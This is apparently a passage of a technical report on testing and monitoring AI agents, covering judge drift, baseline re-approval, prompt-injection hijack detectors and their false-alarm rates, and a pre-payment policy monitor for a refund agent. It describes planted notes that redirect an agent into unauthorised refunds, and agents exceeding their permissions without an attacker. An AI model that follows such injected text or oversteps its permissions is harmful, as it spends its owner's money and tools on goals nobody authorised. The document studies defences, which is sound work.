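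A harder problem is that people revise their criteria while applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

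Nine practitioners with experience building language-model products thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad marks to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

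People add criteria as they read outputs, which is a good reason to read some before finalising a specification. Both participants who graded some outputs first found this useful, though grading first didn't stop people from refining their criteria afterwards. Reinterpreting existing criteria is more worrying. The original rule about proper nouns may have been too strict, or participants may have relaxed it because the model kept breaking it. The study had no independent standard for deciding between these explanations. A shop faces the same risk if its reviewers read fifty replies that don't say when the money will arrive and stop expecting a date, so anyone who relaxes a rule should write down the reason.

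Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, which keep hearing new cases. Their view is plausible for tone and relevance, but a rule such as a 200-dollar cap probably doesn't depend on what the reviewer has just read. Nine short sessions on one main task also can't establish the claim, and the study didn't follow anyone into deployment.

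Criteria drift affects baselines too. If the March reviewers became stricter as they read, they approved the first hundred traces by a looser standard than the last hundred. Regrading some early traces at the end would reveal this.

Later work has tried to accommodate the phenomenon instead of preventing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from the outputs, partly by comparing outputs that received different scores. The criteria must also combine into rules that cover every input, which gets harder as the inputs vary more.

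### When the judge changes

An update to the judge model can make an unchanged agent look much worse. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of research papers. A newer version of Claude Opus had an acceptance rate 52 percentage points lower than its predecessor's on the same 183 papers, and Gemini's rate fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on between 0 and 5 papers, so variation between runs can't explain the drops.

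It is hard to predict whether a model update will make a judge harsher or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that all five updates it examined changed how severely the judge marked essays, but not in a consistent direction, even within one provider's family of models. A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, and found a robust improvement only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size.

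An updated judge can also lose the ability to distinguish good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the grader of research proposals, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Two random selections of that size would differ by 70% on average. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them.

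The owner can separate a change in the judge from a change in the agent by regrading old traces. Let J be the old judge and J′ the new one, B the old traces and C the current ones, and J(B) the share of B that J passes. Then

J′(C) − J(B) = [J′(B) − J(B)] + [J′(C) − J′(B)]

When both the judge and the traces have changed, the owner can separate their effects by having the new judge grade the old traces. Suppose the old judge passed 86% of the March traces and the new judge passes 78% of the current ones. If the new judge passes 82% of the March traces, the change of judge accounts for four of the eight points. The other four come from the agent, or from the requests if those have changed. With 200 old traces, four points is a net change of eight verdicts, so the owner should also check how many verdicts differ when one judge grades the same traces twice.

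Regrading shows that the judge has changed, but finding out which version is right takes traces labelled by people. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, monitors the judge continuously with a fixed set of labelled examples, called anchors. At regular intervals the current judge regrades one anchor, and the software places a small bet that the gap between judge and human has changed since the start. If the gap hasn't changed, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%. A large gain is therefore good evidence that the judge has changed, however often the owner checks. Li raises the required gain in proportion to the number of criteria and directions monitored.

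The main monitor tracks the scores of new outputs. If the anchor scores trigger an alarm before that monitor does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, Li attributes the change to the judge. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs. When a stricter grading prompt also set off the main monitor, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A conventional significance test, repeated at every new anchor score, raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

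Li worked alone, and neither test involved agent traces. The rule can also lead an owner to overlook a real decline, because the verdict is still "judge" if the agent gets worse around the time its judge changes. After a "judge" verdict, the owner should grade old and new traces with the same judge before dismissing the alert.

### A procedure for re-approval

Renewing a baseline means deciding what the agent should do, so the person responsible for the refund policy should make that decision. The engineer who changed the agent can propose a new baseline but shouldn't be the only person to approve it. The shop also needs a fixed review date, even if there are no alerts, because an agent that still follows last year's policy will match last year's baseline. The evidence and record could work as follows.

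1. Before rerunning anything, write down what should change. For the new refund period, this might be: "Treat orders from 31 to 60 days old like newer ones. Change nothing else."
2. Have the current judge regrade old traces that people have labelled. If its verdicts have changed, deal with that first.
3. Run the old and new agents on the same saved requests, and sort the differences into expected and unexpected ones.
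4. Read every trace in which a payment or an escalation changed, and a random sample of the others. If 59 random traces contain no fault, the share of faulty traces is below 5% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewers notice faults. The March reviewers didn't, so the display should put the amount the customer paid next to the refund.
5. Decide on each kind of difference separately. Jest's *Snapshot Testing* documents a mode that steps through failed snapshots one at a time and lets the developer update or skip each. For an agent, the policy owner could accept the new treatment of late orders and reject an unexplained fall in lookups. Any change to the written rule should take effect at the same time.
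6. Keep the old baseline, with the approver's name, the date, the reason, the versions of the agent and judge, and any faults left unrepaired. Keep reporting the distance from the first baseline as well as from the latest, because a series of small approvals otherwise amounts to a rolling baseline.

The full procedure takes hours, and an owner who requires it for every reworded reply will soon go back to approving changes without reading them. It makes sense to reserve it for payments, escalations and rule changes.

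### Two official rules on change

Regulators have also had to decide when an approval stops being valid. The EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices are useful comparisons, though they are unlikely to require re-approval of a shop's refund agent.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after a system's release that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties on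 high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

The FDA lets a manufacturer get planned changes to a device authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device and to assess the cumulative effect of all the changes.

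| | Re-approval by the shop | EU AI Act | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a new approval | New policy, a difference the shop wants to accept, or a review date | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Significant change outside the plan |
| Point of comparison | Latest and first baselines, and the current rules | The Act's requirements and the intended purpose | The device without the modifications |
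| Agreed in advance | Expected differences | Changes covered by the initial assessment | Modifications and how to test them |

The EU definition is closer to a specification test, because a large change in behaviour isn't substantial if the system still complies and serves the same purpose. The FDA's approach also uses a frozen baseline. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, US law allows comparison only with the version of the existing device from before any changes under a plan, so a series of authorised changes can't gradually move the standard.

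The shop could adopt a change plan for updates to its rented model. It would approve the saved requests, the thresholds and the response to a failure in advance. An update that met the thresholds would then need only an entry in the record. The person responsible for the refund rule would still have to decide on any change to it.

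## Detecting hijacked agents

Prompt injection is text that redirects an agent when the agent reads it, for example in an email, on a web page or in a note attached to an order. The agent then works towards the attacker's goal, using the tools and permissions its owner gave it.

A hijacked agent does damage through tool calls, so the hijack usually leaves evidence in the trace. Suppose a planted note leads the refund agent to pay out 900 dollars. The payment breaks the 200-dollar cap and resembles nothing in the accepted record, so either a specification test or a drift monitor would flag it. Now suppose the agent refunds an order that qualifies under the rule but that the customer never mentioned. The amount is within the cap, and a lookup followed by a payment is normal for this agent. To catch this payment, a tester has to compare it with the customer's message. This is still a specification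 test, but the specification is the customer's request and applies only to that run.

### Unusual behaviour and forbidden behaviour

Security researchers faced the same choice long before agents existed. Denning (1987), in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, proposed building statistical profiles of how people normally use a computer system and flagging departures from them. The premise is that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally. If so, the people building the detector don't need to know in advance which weakness an intruder will exploit. But the detector will also flag an employee who changes jobs and starts opening different files.

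Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs. They recorded a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, during normal runs. For each call, they noted which calls came one step later, two steps later and so on, up to a distance k. A new run is suspicious to the extent that it contains pairs missing from this database. A run of L calls has

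k × (L − (k + 1) / 2)

pairs in total.

The same method works on an agent's steps. If the accepted trace is lookup, pay, reply, and k is 2, the database contains three pairs: a payment one step after a lookup, a reply two steps after a lookup, and a reply one step after a payment. A run that goes lookup, pay, pay, reply has 2 × (4 − 1.5) = 5 pairs. Three of them are new, so the mismatch rate is 60% and the duplicate payment is easy to detect. A payment of $480 instead of $48 would produce no mismatch, because the method ignores arguments.

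Forrest and colleagues tested this mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages chosen to cover its normal uses, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. With a window of six calls, traces of successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless accident, in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than the rates for three of the seven attack traces. The mismatch rate therefore indicates unusual behavior but is a poor guide to whether that behavior is an attack.

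Forrest and colleagues note that defining normal too narrowly causes many false alarms, while defining it too broadly makes the detector tolerate some attacks. Their experiment provides little evidence of how many false alarms to expect, because whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, they added it to the database. This guaranteed a final score of zero on normal mail.

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to suit most programs because a program's code is fixed and makes its system calls in the same places each time. Agents are less regular. When Yagubyan repeated identical tasks, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of only 0.87. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss intruders who use someone else's account. A hijacked agent poses a similar problem because it acts under its own legitimate account.

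Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems*, wrote down what each program was supposed to do and searched its logs for violations. The usual alternative at the time was to look for known patterns of attack. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that this requires knowing a program's weaknesses beforehand, and that these are often subtle and hard to find. A specification of correct behaviour can catch an attack on an undiscovered weakness, as long as the attack makes the program do something the specification forbids.

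Both approaches could therefore catch unknown attacks, but they produce different errors. Checking against a specification raises no alarm at behaviour that is rare but permitted, so its false alarms come mainly from errors in the specification. However, someone has to write a specification for every program. Forrest and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method avoided this work by recording normal runs instead.

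### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because hijacks are probably rare. Let p be the share of runs that attackers hijack, d the share of hijacked runs that the detector flags, and f the share of clean runs that it flags. By Bayes' theorem,

share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose attackers hijack one of the refund agent's runs in 10,000, and a detector flags 99% of hijacked runs and 1% of clean ones. In a million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 hijacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same figures for a medical test before discussing computer intrusion.

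| Hijacks flagged | Clean runs flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, while catching every hijack makes almost no difference to it. Axelsson found the same for a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that catches every intrusion still needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% at that false-alarm rate, the share falls to about 58%. Axelsson doubted that staff would keep responding if half the alarms were false, although his evidence came from power stations and factories because nobody had studied the question in computer security.

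Showing that a detector is good enough also takes a lot of data. To show that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 independent clean runs with no alerts.

The formula applies to both specification tests and baseline comparisons, but a false alarm about hijacking is usually less wasteful when it comes from a specification test. If the refund agent pays 900 dollars because of its own error and not an attack, the shop still wants to know about the payment. A baseline comparison may flag a run that is merely unusual and contains nothing to fix.

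Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect anomalies in network traffic, although researchers had proposed many such systems. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and there was little public data for realistic tests. Each false alarm takes an analyst time to investigate, and the analyst starts with little to go on because the detector reports that something is unusual but not what it means.

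Organisations that deploy agents seem to have similar trouble. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees for its 2026 report. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* describes the finding differently, reporting that nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective.

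Such a sharp split suggests respondents had different things in mind. IT Brew also reports that 87% of teams said they had mostly or comprehensively implemented baselining. But Help Net Security reports that 76.2% had baselines for how people sign in, while only about half had them for agents, so the 87% probably reflects monitoring of people more than of agents. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use. The company has an interest in presenting this as an unsolved problem, and respondents were rating their own organisations.

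### Testing detectors at realistic attack rates

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations to see whether researchers account for the rarity of attacks when they test detectors on agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six did not test on data from a second source.

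They then ran their own tests of several detectors on two sets of traces. The first, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic traces from five fields, including banking and medicine, all generated by a Llama model. The second consists of recorded runs from AgentDojo of five commercial models on simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It includes 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 clean ones, plus 4,987 failed attacks that they scored separately.

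Most of the detectors learned from labelled examples of attacked and clean traces. The simplest used general features of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the variety of tools. Another also counted how often the agent called each tool. A third, a small neural network, took the sequence of tool calls as input, and a fourth used word frequencies in the full text of the trace.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, which needs no training on either set. A language model reads the original request and the agent's tool calls so far, then judges whether the newest call serves some purpose the user never asked for. The monitor flags the whole trace if it finds one such call.

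The table shows results on AgentDrift when all the tools were familiar. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacked traces above clean ones. The last column assumes that attackers hijack 2% of sessions.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks flagged | Clean traces flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
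| Order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

About half the traces in the test set were attacks, and roughly 80% of the alerts from the detector with tool counts were real. With the same threshold and an attack rate of 2%, 1,000 sessions would produce 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, there would be about 2,500 false alarms for each real alert.

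The share of alerts that are real also depends on which clean traces a tester includes. AgentDrift includes some "hard negatives", harmless traces that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector with tool counts flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of ordinary clean traces. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be real if all clean sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An owner whose agent often does unusual but legitimate things should expect a figure closer to 3.9%.

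The perfect result for word frequencies is misleading because the detector had learned to recognise templates. The generator had used a different template for each category of trace, so the term "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the ordinary clean traces used for training but in only 4.6% of the attacked ones. Even without this flaw, zero false alarms on 825 clean traces would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were hijacked, only about 2% of alerts would be real.

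### Unfamiliar tools

When an owner gives an agent a new tool, the agent's normal traces change. Abbasi and colleagues measured this change by tool coverage, the share of calls in the test traces that use a tool seen in training. They lowered coverage by hiding tool names at test time and changing nothing else.

As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the AUC of the detector that reads tools in order dropped from 0.936 to 0.674, and the share of clean traces it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The AUC of the detector with tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787, while that of the detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830. The detector that reads tools in order thus went from the most accurate of the three on familiar tools to the least accurate on unfamiliar ones. The rankings changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so this problem can occur even when some of an agent's tools are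 familiar.

The problem arose because the neural network used a single placeholder for all unknown tools, but every tool in the training data was known, so it never saw the placeholder in training. Abbasi and colleagues fixed most of the problem by replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. The improved network had an AUC of 0.943 when the tools were familiar and 0.794 when none were, and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

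This was an extreme test. When a group of tasks were held out in the recorded AgentDojo runs, the detectors with and without tool counts did not consistently swap ranks. Fixed thresholds were a wider problem. One detector converted each step into an embedding, so unfamiliar tool names posed no special difficulty. When trained on four of AgentDrift's fields and tested on the fifth, it still ranked attacks well. But it flagged up to 10.6% of clean traces, compared with 0.1% before, and in two fields it missed many more attacks than expected.

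### Moving to a different benchmark

When Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, none did better than chance.

| Detector | AUC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
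| Word frequencies | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The last column shows that the same designs can work on AgentDojo if trained on its own traces. However, the 0.996 for word frequencies again reflects how the benchmark was made. Five fixed phrases from the attacks, which real attackers have no reason to use, appeared in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no clean ones.

AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It may have done better than the trained detectors because it judges each action against the user's request, which matters in any setting, whereas they had learned the peculiarities of one data set. The experiment can't confirm this because the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful hijack, and because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it.

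Good rankings still didn't produce usable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked and 17.3% of clean AgentDojo traces, so at a 2% attack rate fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of clean traces, and about a third of alerts would be real. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 20% to 59%, because there were few clean traces. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the worst in the table, and about one alert in 18 would be real.

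Part of the difficulty may come from flagging a whole run because of one step. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independent of the other steps, it will flag 9.6% of harmless ten-step runs.

### Normal traces, permissions and requests

All the trained detectors in these experiments had seen labelled attacks, so none was a pure baseline comparison. An owner who has only accepted traces has less to work with, but the baseline comes from the owner's own agent, so it doesn't have to transfer from someone else's benchmark. It is more likely to have the weakness that appeared with unfamiliar tools, because any legitimate change to the agent makes the record less relevant. Renewing the record automatically brings back the risk of gradual change, and Axelsson notes that a self-learning detector may come to accept an intruder's behaviour as ordinary.

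Several systems in the audit combine learned behaviour with explicit rules. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed how the developers had tested these systems but didn't run the systems themselves.

TraceAegis is an anomaly detector that applies a hierarchy of rules and a set of behavioural constraints summarised by a language model. But the constraints look much like a specification, and an owner could review them before adoption. About half of the test traces were attacks or anomalies, and the developers did not test TraceAegis under changed conditions or on a second benchmark.

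Praetor represents permitted behaviour as an automaton, a map of states and the allowed moves between them, and uses embeddings to check the arguments of each tool call. It was the only one of the eleven that was tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. Another test replaced 20% of the tools, but only in harmless traffic, so it measured the effect on false alarms but not on detection. The harmless traces and the attacks came from different benchmarks, so some of the measured difference between them could come from the benchmarks rather than from the attacks.

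Agent-Sentry first applies a trained classifier or rules, then a list of permitted actions, and finally a judge model. Attacks made up 38.7% of its main test set and 81.2% of a second set with the same agents and tools. Its developers checked how it handled new user tasks and different prompt styles.

These tests can't show which approach is best, because the systems faced different attacks and the developers reported different measures. Some of the results also look better than they would in use, because attacks made up a larger share of the test runs. If a detector flags 95% of hijacked runs and 5% of clean ones, 95% of its alerts are real when half the runs are hijacked. That falls to 28% when 2% of runs are hijacked, and to 0.2% when one in 10,000 is.

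Abbasi and colleagues didn't test a detector that checks permissions, so their experiments offer no direct comparison. A permission violation is weak evidence of a hijack, because agents in the authorisation benchmark described earlier often overstepped their boundaries with no attacker present. But the owner has good reason to block such an action whatever caused it, and can decide to do so without knowing how common hijacks are.

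Permissions can't stop the refund for the order that the customer never mentioned, because the agent is allowed to issue it. Checking the refund against the customer's request can catch it, and this doesn't require a judge model when code can compare the two order numbers. For less clear-cut cases, a monitor like AlignmentCheck covers more but makes more mistakes. On AgentDojo, the Llama version flagged 21.2% of failed attacks and the Claude version flagged 6.3%. These alerts are false positives if the owner wants to find hijacked runs, but a security team might still want to know about the attempts.

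Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, which is too late to stop a payment. A monitor that judges each action against the request could run before the agent pays, as a permission rule can. But if it blocks 17% of honest customers' cases, the shop will probably switch it off. Sending flagged cases to a person is more tolerable if the shop has enough reviewers. A shop that has 10,000 runs a month and time to review 50 alerts can handle a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, far below that of any detector in the table except word frequencies.

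An owner can measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on the agent's own accepted traces, and raise the threshold if there are too many alerts. Raising the threshold doesn't make the detector better at telling attacks from normal runs. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled traces from an unfamiliar field, aiming to restore the original number of alerts. When they assumed a 2% attack rate, the detector that reads tools in order caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the reset.

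## Choosing and combining the two checks

An owner has to choose a check for each requirement, not for the agent as a whole. The refund agent, for example, needs exact limits on what it pays, but no rule can cover everything it might write in an apology.

The choice depends first on whether people can write the requirement down and check it. If they can, they can use a specification test, which doesn't take the agent's past behaviour as its standard, so an old fault can't become part of that standard. If people recognise a good answer but can't say what makes it good, accepted examples are the only standard they have.

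When a single violation would do serious damage, code has to enforce the rule before the agent acts. Comparing the agent's behavior to a baseline detects a violation only after it happens, and passing specification tests, however many times, doesn't rule out a future violation.

A baseline also requires trustworthy past behaviour and a fairly stable task. If the reviewers never checked the payments in the March traces, those traces can't be used to judge later payments. A shop that revises its refund policy every month would spend most of its time re-approving traces, whereas changing a number in a specification rule takes a minute.

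A rule about a single action can be checked from the first run, but a comparison of rates needs many runs. With 40 runs in each group, a test at 5% significance has 90% power to detect a fall from 98% only if the rate drops to about 73% or lower.

Finally, other software may rely on features of the agent's output that the specification doesn't guarantee. For example, an accounting program might assume that the amount comes last in the agent's case summary. If the order changes, the summary can still satisfy every written rule but cause the program to record the wrong amount.

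| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People can write the requirement, and code or a tested judge model can check it | Specification | The verdict can't inherit an old fault |
| People recognise good behaviour but can't define it | Baseline | Accepted examples are the only standard |
| One violation would be intolerable | Specification, with code that blocks the action | A comparison finds the violation too late |
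| Nobody reviewed the past behaviour, or it has known faults | Specification | A baseline would protect the faults |
| The task or policy changes often | Specification | Every wanted change makes the record out of date |
| There are too few runs to estimate a rate | Specification for single actions, human review for the rest | Chance would swamp a comparison |
| Other software relies on unstated features of the output | Both | The rules cover the promised format, the record covers the rest |
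| The owner changes the agent on purpose | Both | The rules judge the new version, the comparison finds the cases that changed |
| There is no accepted history and no clear requirement | Neither: human review | There is nothing to check against |

A requirement can match several rows. If violating it would be intolerable, that outweighs everything else. A record that nobody has reviewed is no use as a baseline, even if the task is stable and there are many runs.

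The last row describes many new agents. People have to read the traces for a while and note why they accept or reject each one. Those notes are the first draft of a specification, and the accepted traces can become the first baseline. "Neither" applies only to the unclear requirement, since even a new agent can have clear ones, such as a spending limit.

Kindlmann lists five things he would baseline: high-risk workflows that act on outside systems, outputs whose tone or compliance matters, structured data that other programs read, long-running agents whose style of behaviour matters, and prompts that would take a lot of work to specify in full. Most of this list agrees with the table. He also warns against relying on baselines for hard safety requirements, saying of a forbidden call to delete a user, "do not hope semantic similarity catches that". Baselining high-risk workflows is consistent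 with this warning if the baseline supplements the rules on those workflows and never replaces them.

### Trying the table on different agents

A ban on deleting customer accounts should be a rule in code, because it is easy to write and even one violation is intolerable. Comparing the agent's replies with earlier ones would be nearly useless, because an agent that starts deleting accounts after paying refunds may still send customers the same message. The best protection is to give the agent no means of deleting accounts. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an evaluation should look at the unauthorised effects an agent could still produce as well as at what it did. An agent that can send commands to the customer database can delete an account without calling the deletion tool, and a rule that names only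 that tool would miss it.

The tone of medical advice needs both checks. A rule can check whether the assistant offered a diagnosis when its job is to explain appointments. Comparing the reply with examples that clinicians have accepted is an easier way to judge whether it sounded calm without being dismissive. The clinicians need to have read those examples for tone, since a reviewer who was checking only the facts may have approved some brusque replies.

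For structured data that another program reads, a schema can require an order number and a numeric amount, but it may not specify whether an optional field is usually empty or whether an amount is written as "48" or "48.00". Comparing fields with the accepted record catches changes in these details. When the owner learns that the other program depends on one of these details, it belongs in the schema, and that field no longer needs the comparison.

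An open-ended research agent is harder to check because its task differs every time. Last month's reports are a poor guide to what this month's should contain, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Rules can still cap its budget, restrict the data it reads and require that every work it cites exists, but an expert has to judge the quality of its findings. Kindlmann's recommendation to baseline long-running agents makes sense for this agent's cost and for habits such as checking sources, but much less for its conclusions.

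A deliberate model upgrade needs both checks. An upgrade is meant to change some behavior, so a difference from the baseline isn't necessarily a fault, and specification tests are needed to show whether the new version is acceptable overall. But an average test score can hide cases that used to work and now fail, and comparing the new version with the baseline helps find them.

### Negative flips

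Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the shop runs 200 saved requests through the old and new refund agents.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the agent now mishandles eight requests that it used to handle correctly. If all eight are discount orders, the customers who placed them will see only a decline.

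*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measures this in image classifiers and defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which here is 8/200, or 4.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines it as a share of only the cases the old version got right, which gives 8/180, or 4.4%. The gap is larger when the old version was less accurate. If it had been right on only 40 of the 200 requests, eight flips would be 4% by the first definition and 20% by the second, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

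Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which gave an estimated negative flip rate of 5.2%. Upgrading from AlexNet to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a rate of 3%. They also reduced flips by penalising a new network for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Only the model's provider could do something similar, so this option isn't open to an agent owner who rents the model.

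Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of small open models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, every update broke at least 10 problems that the old model had solved. Each old model had solved at most 125 problems in the final test sets, so each update broke at least 8% of the problems solved before it. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates above 60% for some updates, and more flips when performance improves only slightly. Some of the high rates come from tasks such as summarising, where a slight fall in a continuous score counts as a flip. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that a minor update is safer than a major one.

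Sheng and Lu wanted to predict flips so that software could send risky cases back to the old model. They tried measures such as the new model's confidence and the change in the probabilities it assigns, but none worked best for every task or update. The measures also require access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for most rented models. A cruder option for the shop, if the flips cluster in discount orders, is to keep sending those orders to the old agent for as long as the provider offers the old model, or to send them to a person.

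Before doing either, the shop needs to rule out chance. An unchanged agent that handles each request correctly 95% of the time would show a negative flip on 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, of requests between two runs. That is about nine or ten flips in 200, so the eight in the example may be due to chance. The shop should run each flipped request perhaps ten times on both versions. If the old agent gets a request right nine times out of ten and the new agent only once, the loss is very probably real.

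### A frozen suite judged by constraints

An owner can look for negative flips without comparing wording. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, published in January 2026, describes how to do this in clinical and healthcare software. Its frozen suite combines tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias with failures the team has seen before. Each case has a constraint that the response must meet. For example, an answer about when a patient's visit is due must contain the right range of days, and a request for a diagnosis must lead to a refusal or a safe redirection. Testers also plant invented patient identifiers in the documents and check that these never appear where they shouldn't. To test for bias, they send pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as age or ethnicity and check whether the answers are equally complete.

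Testers rerun the suite after changes to the model, prompts or documents and ignore differences in wording. This seems the right default for an upgrade, because the specification defines what counts as a failure and comparison with the old version shows which failures are new. The shop still needs to compare traces to find changes that no constraint covers. For high-risk uses, the framework adds a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives real requests, including kinds the frozen suite lacks, and the team records its outputs without acting on them. The framework draws on published work and experience with one assistant in a clinical research product, so it offers a sensible design but no measured detection rate.

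### A monitor for the refund agent

The refund agent needs code that checks its rules before every payment, because payments are hard to reverse. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works out the state each proposed call would lead to and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state.

For each payment, the shop's monitor checks that:

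- the agent looked up the same order earlier in the run, and the customer's message concerns that order
- the customer asked within 30 days of delivery and paid no more than 200 dollars
- total refunds on the order, including this one, would not exceed what the customer paid
- no earlier payment on the order is still waiting for confirmation.

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may repeat an operation whose outcome it doesn't know, and the last two rules deal with this danger. Suppose the agent refunds 48 dollars for the kettle, the payment service times out, and the agent tries again. Each payment alone is within the limit. A monitor that adds them up projects a total of 96 dollars on a 48-dollar order and blocks the second payment. To do this, it has to count the first payment even though nobody has confirmed it.

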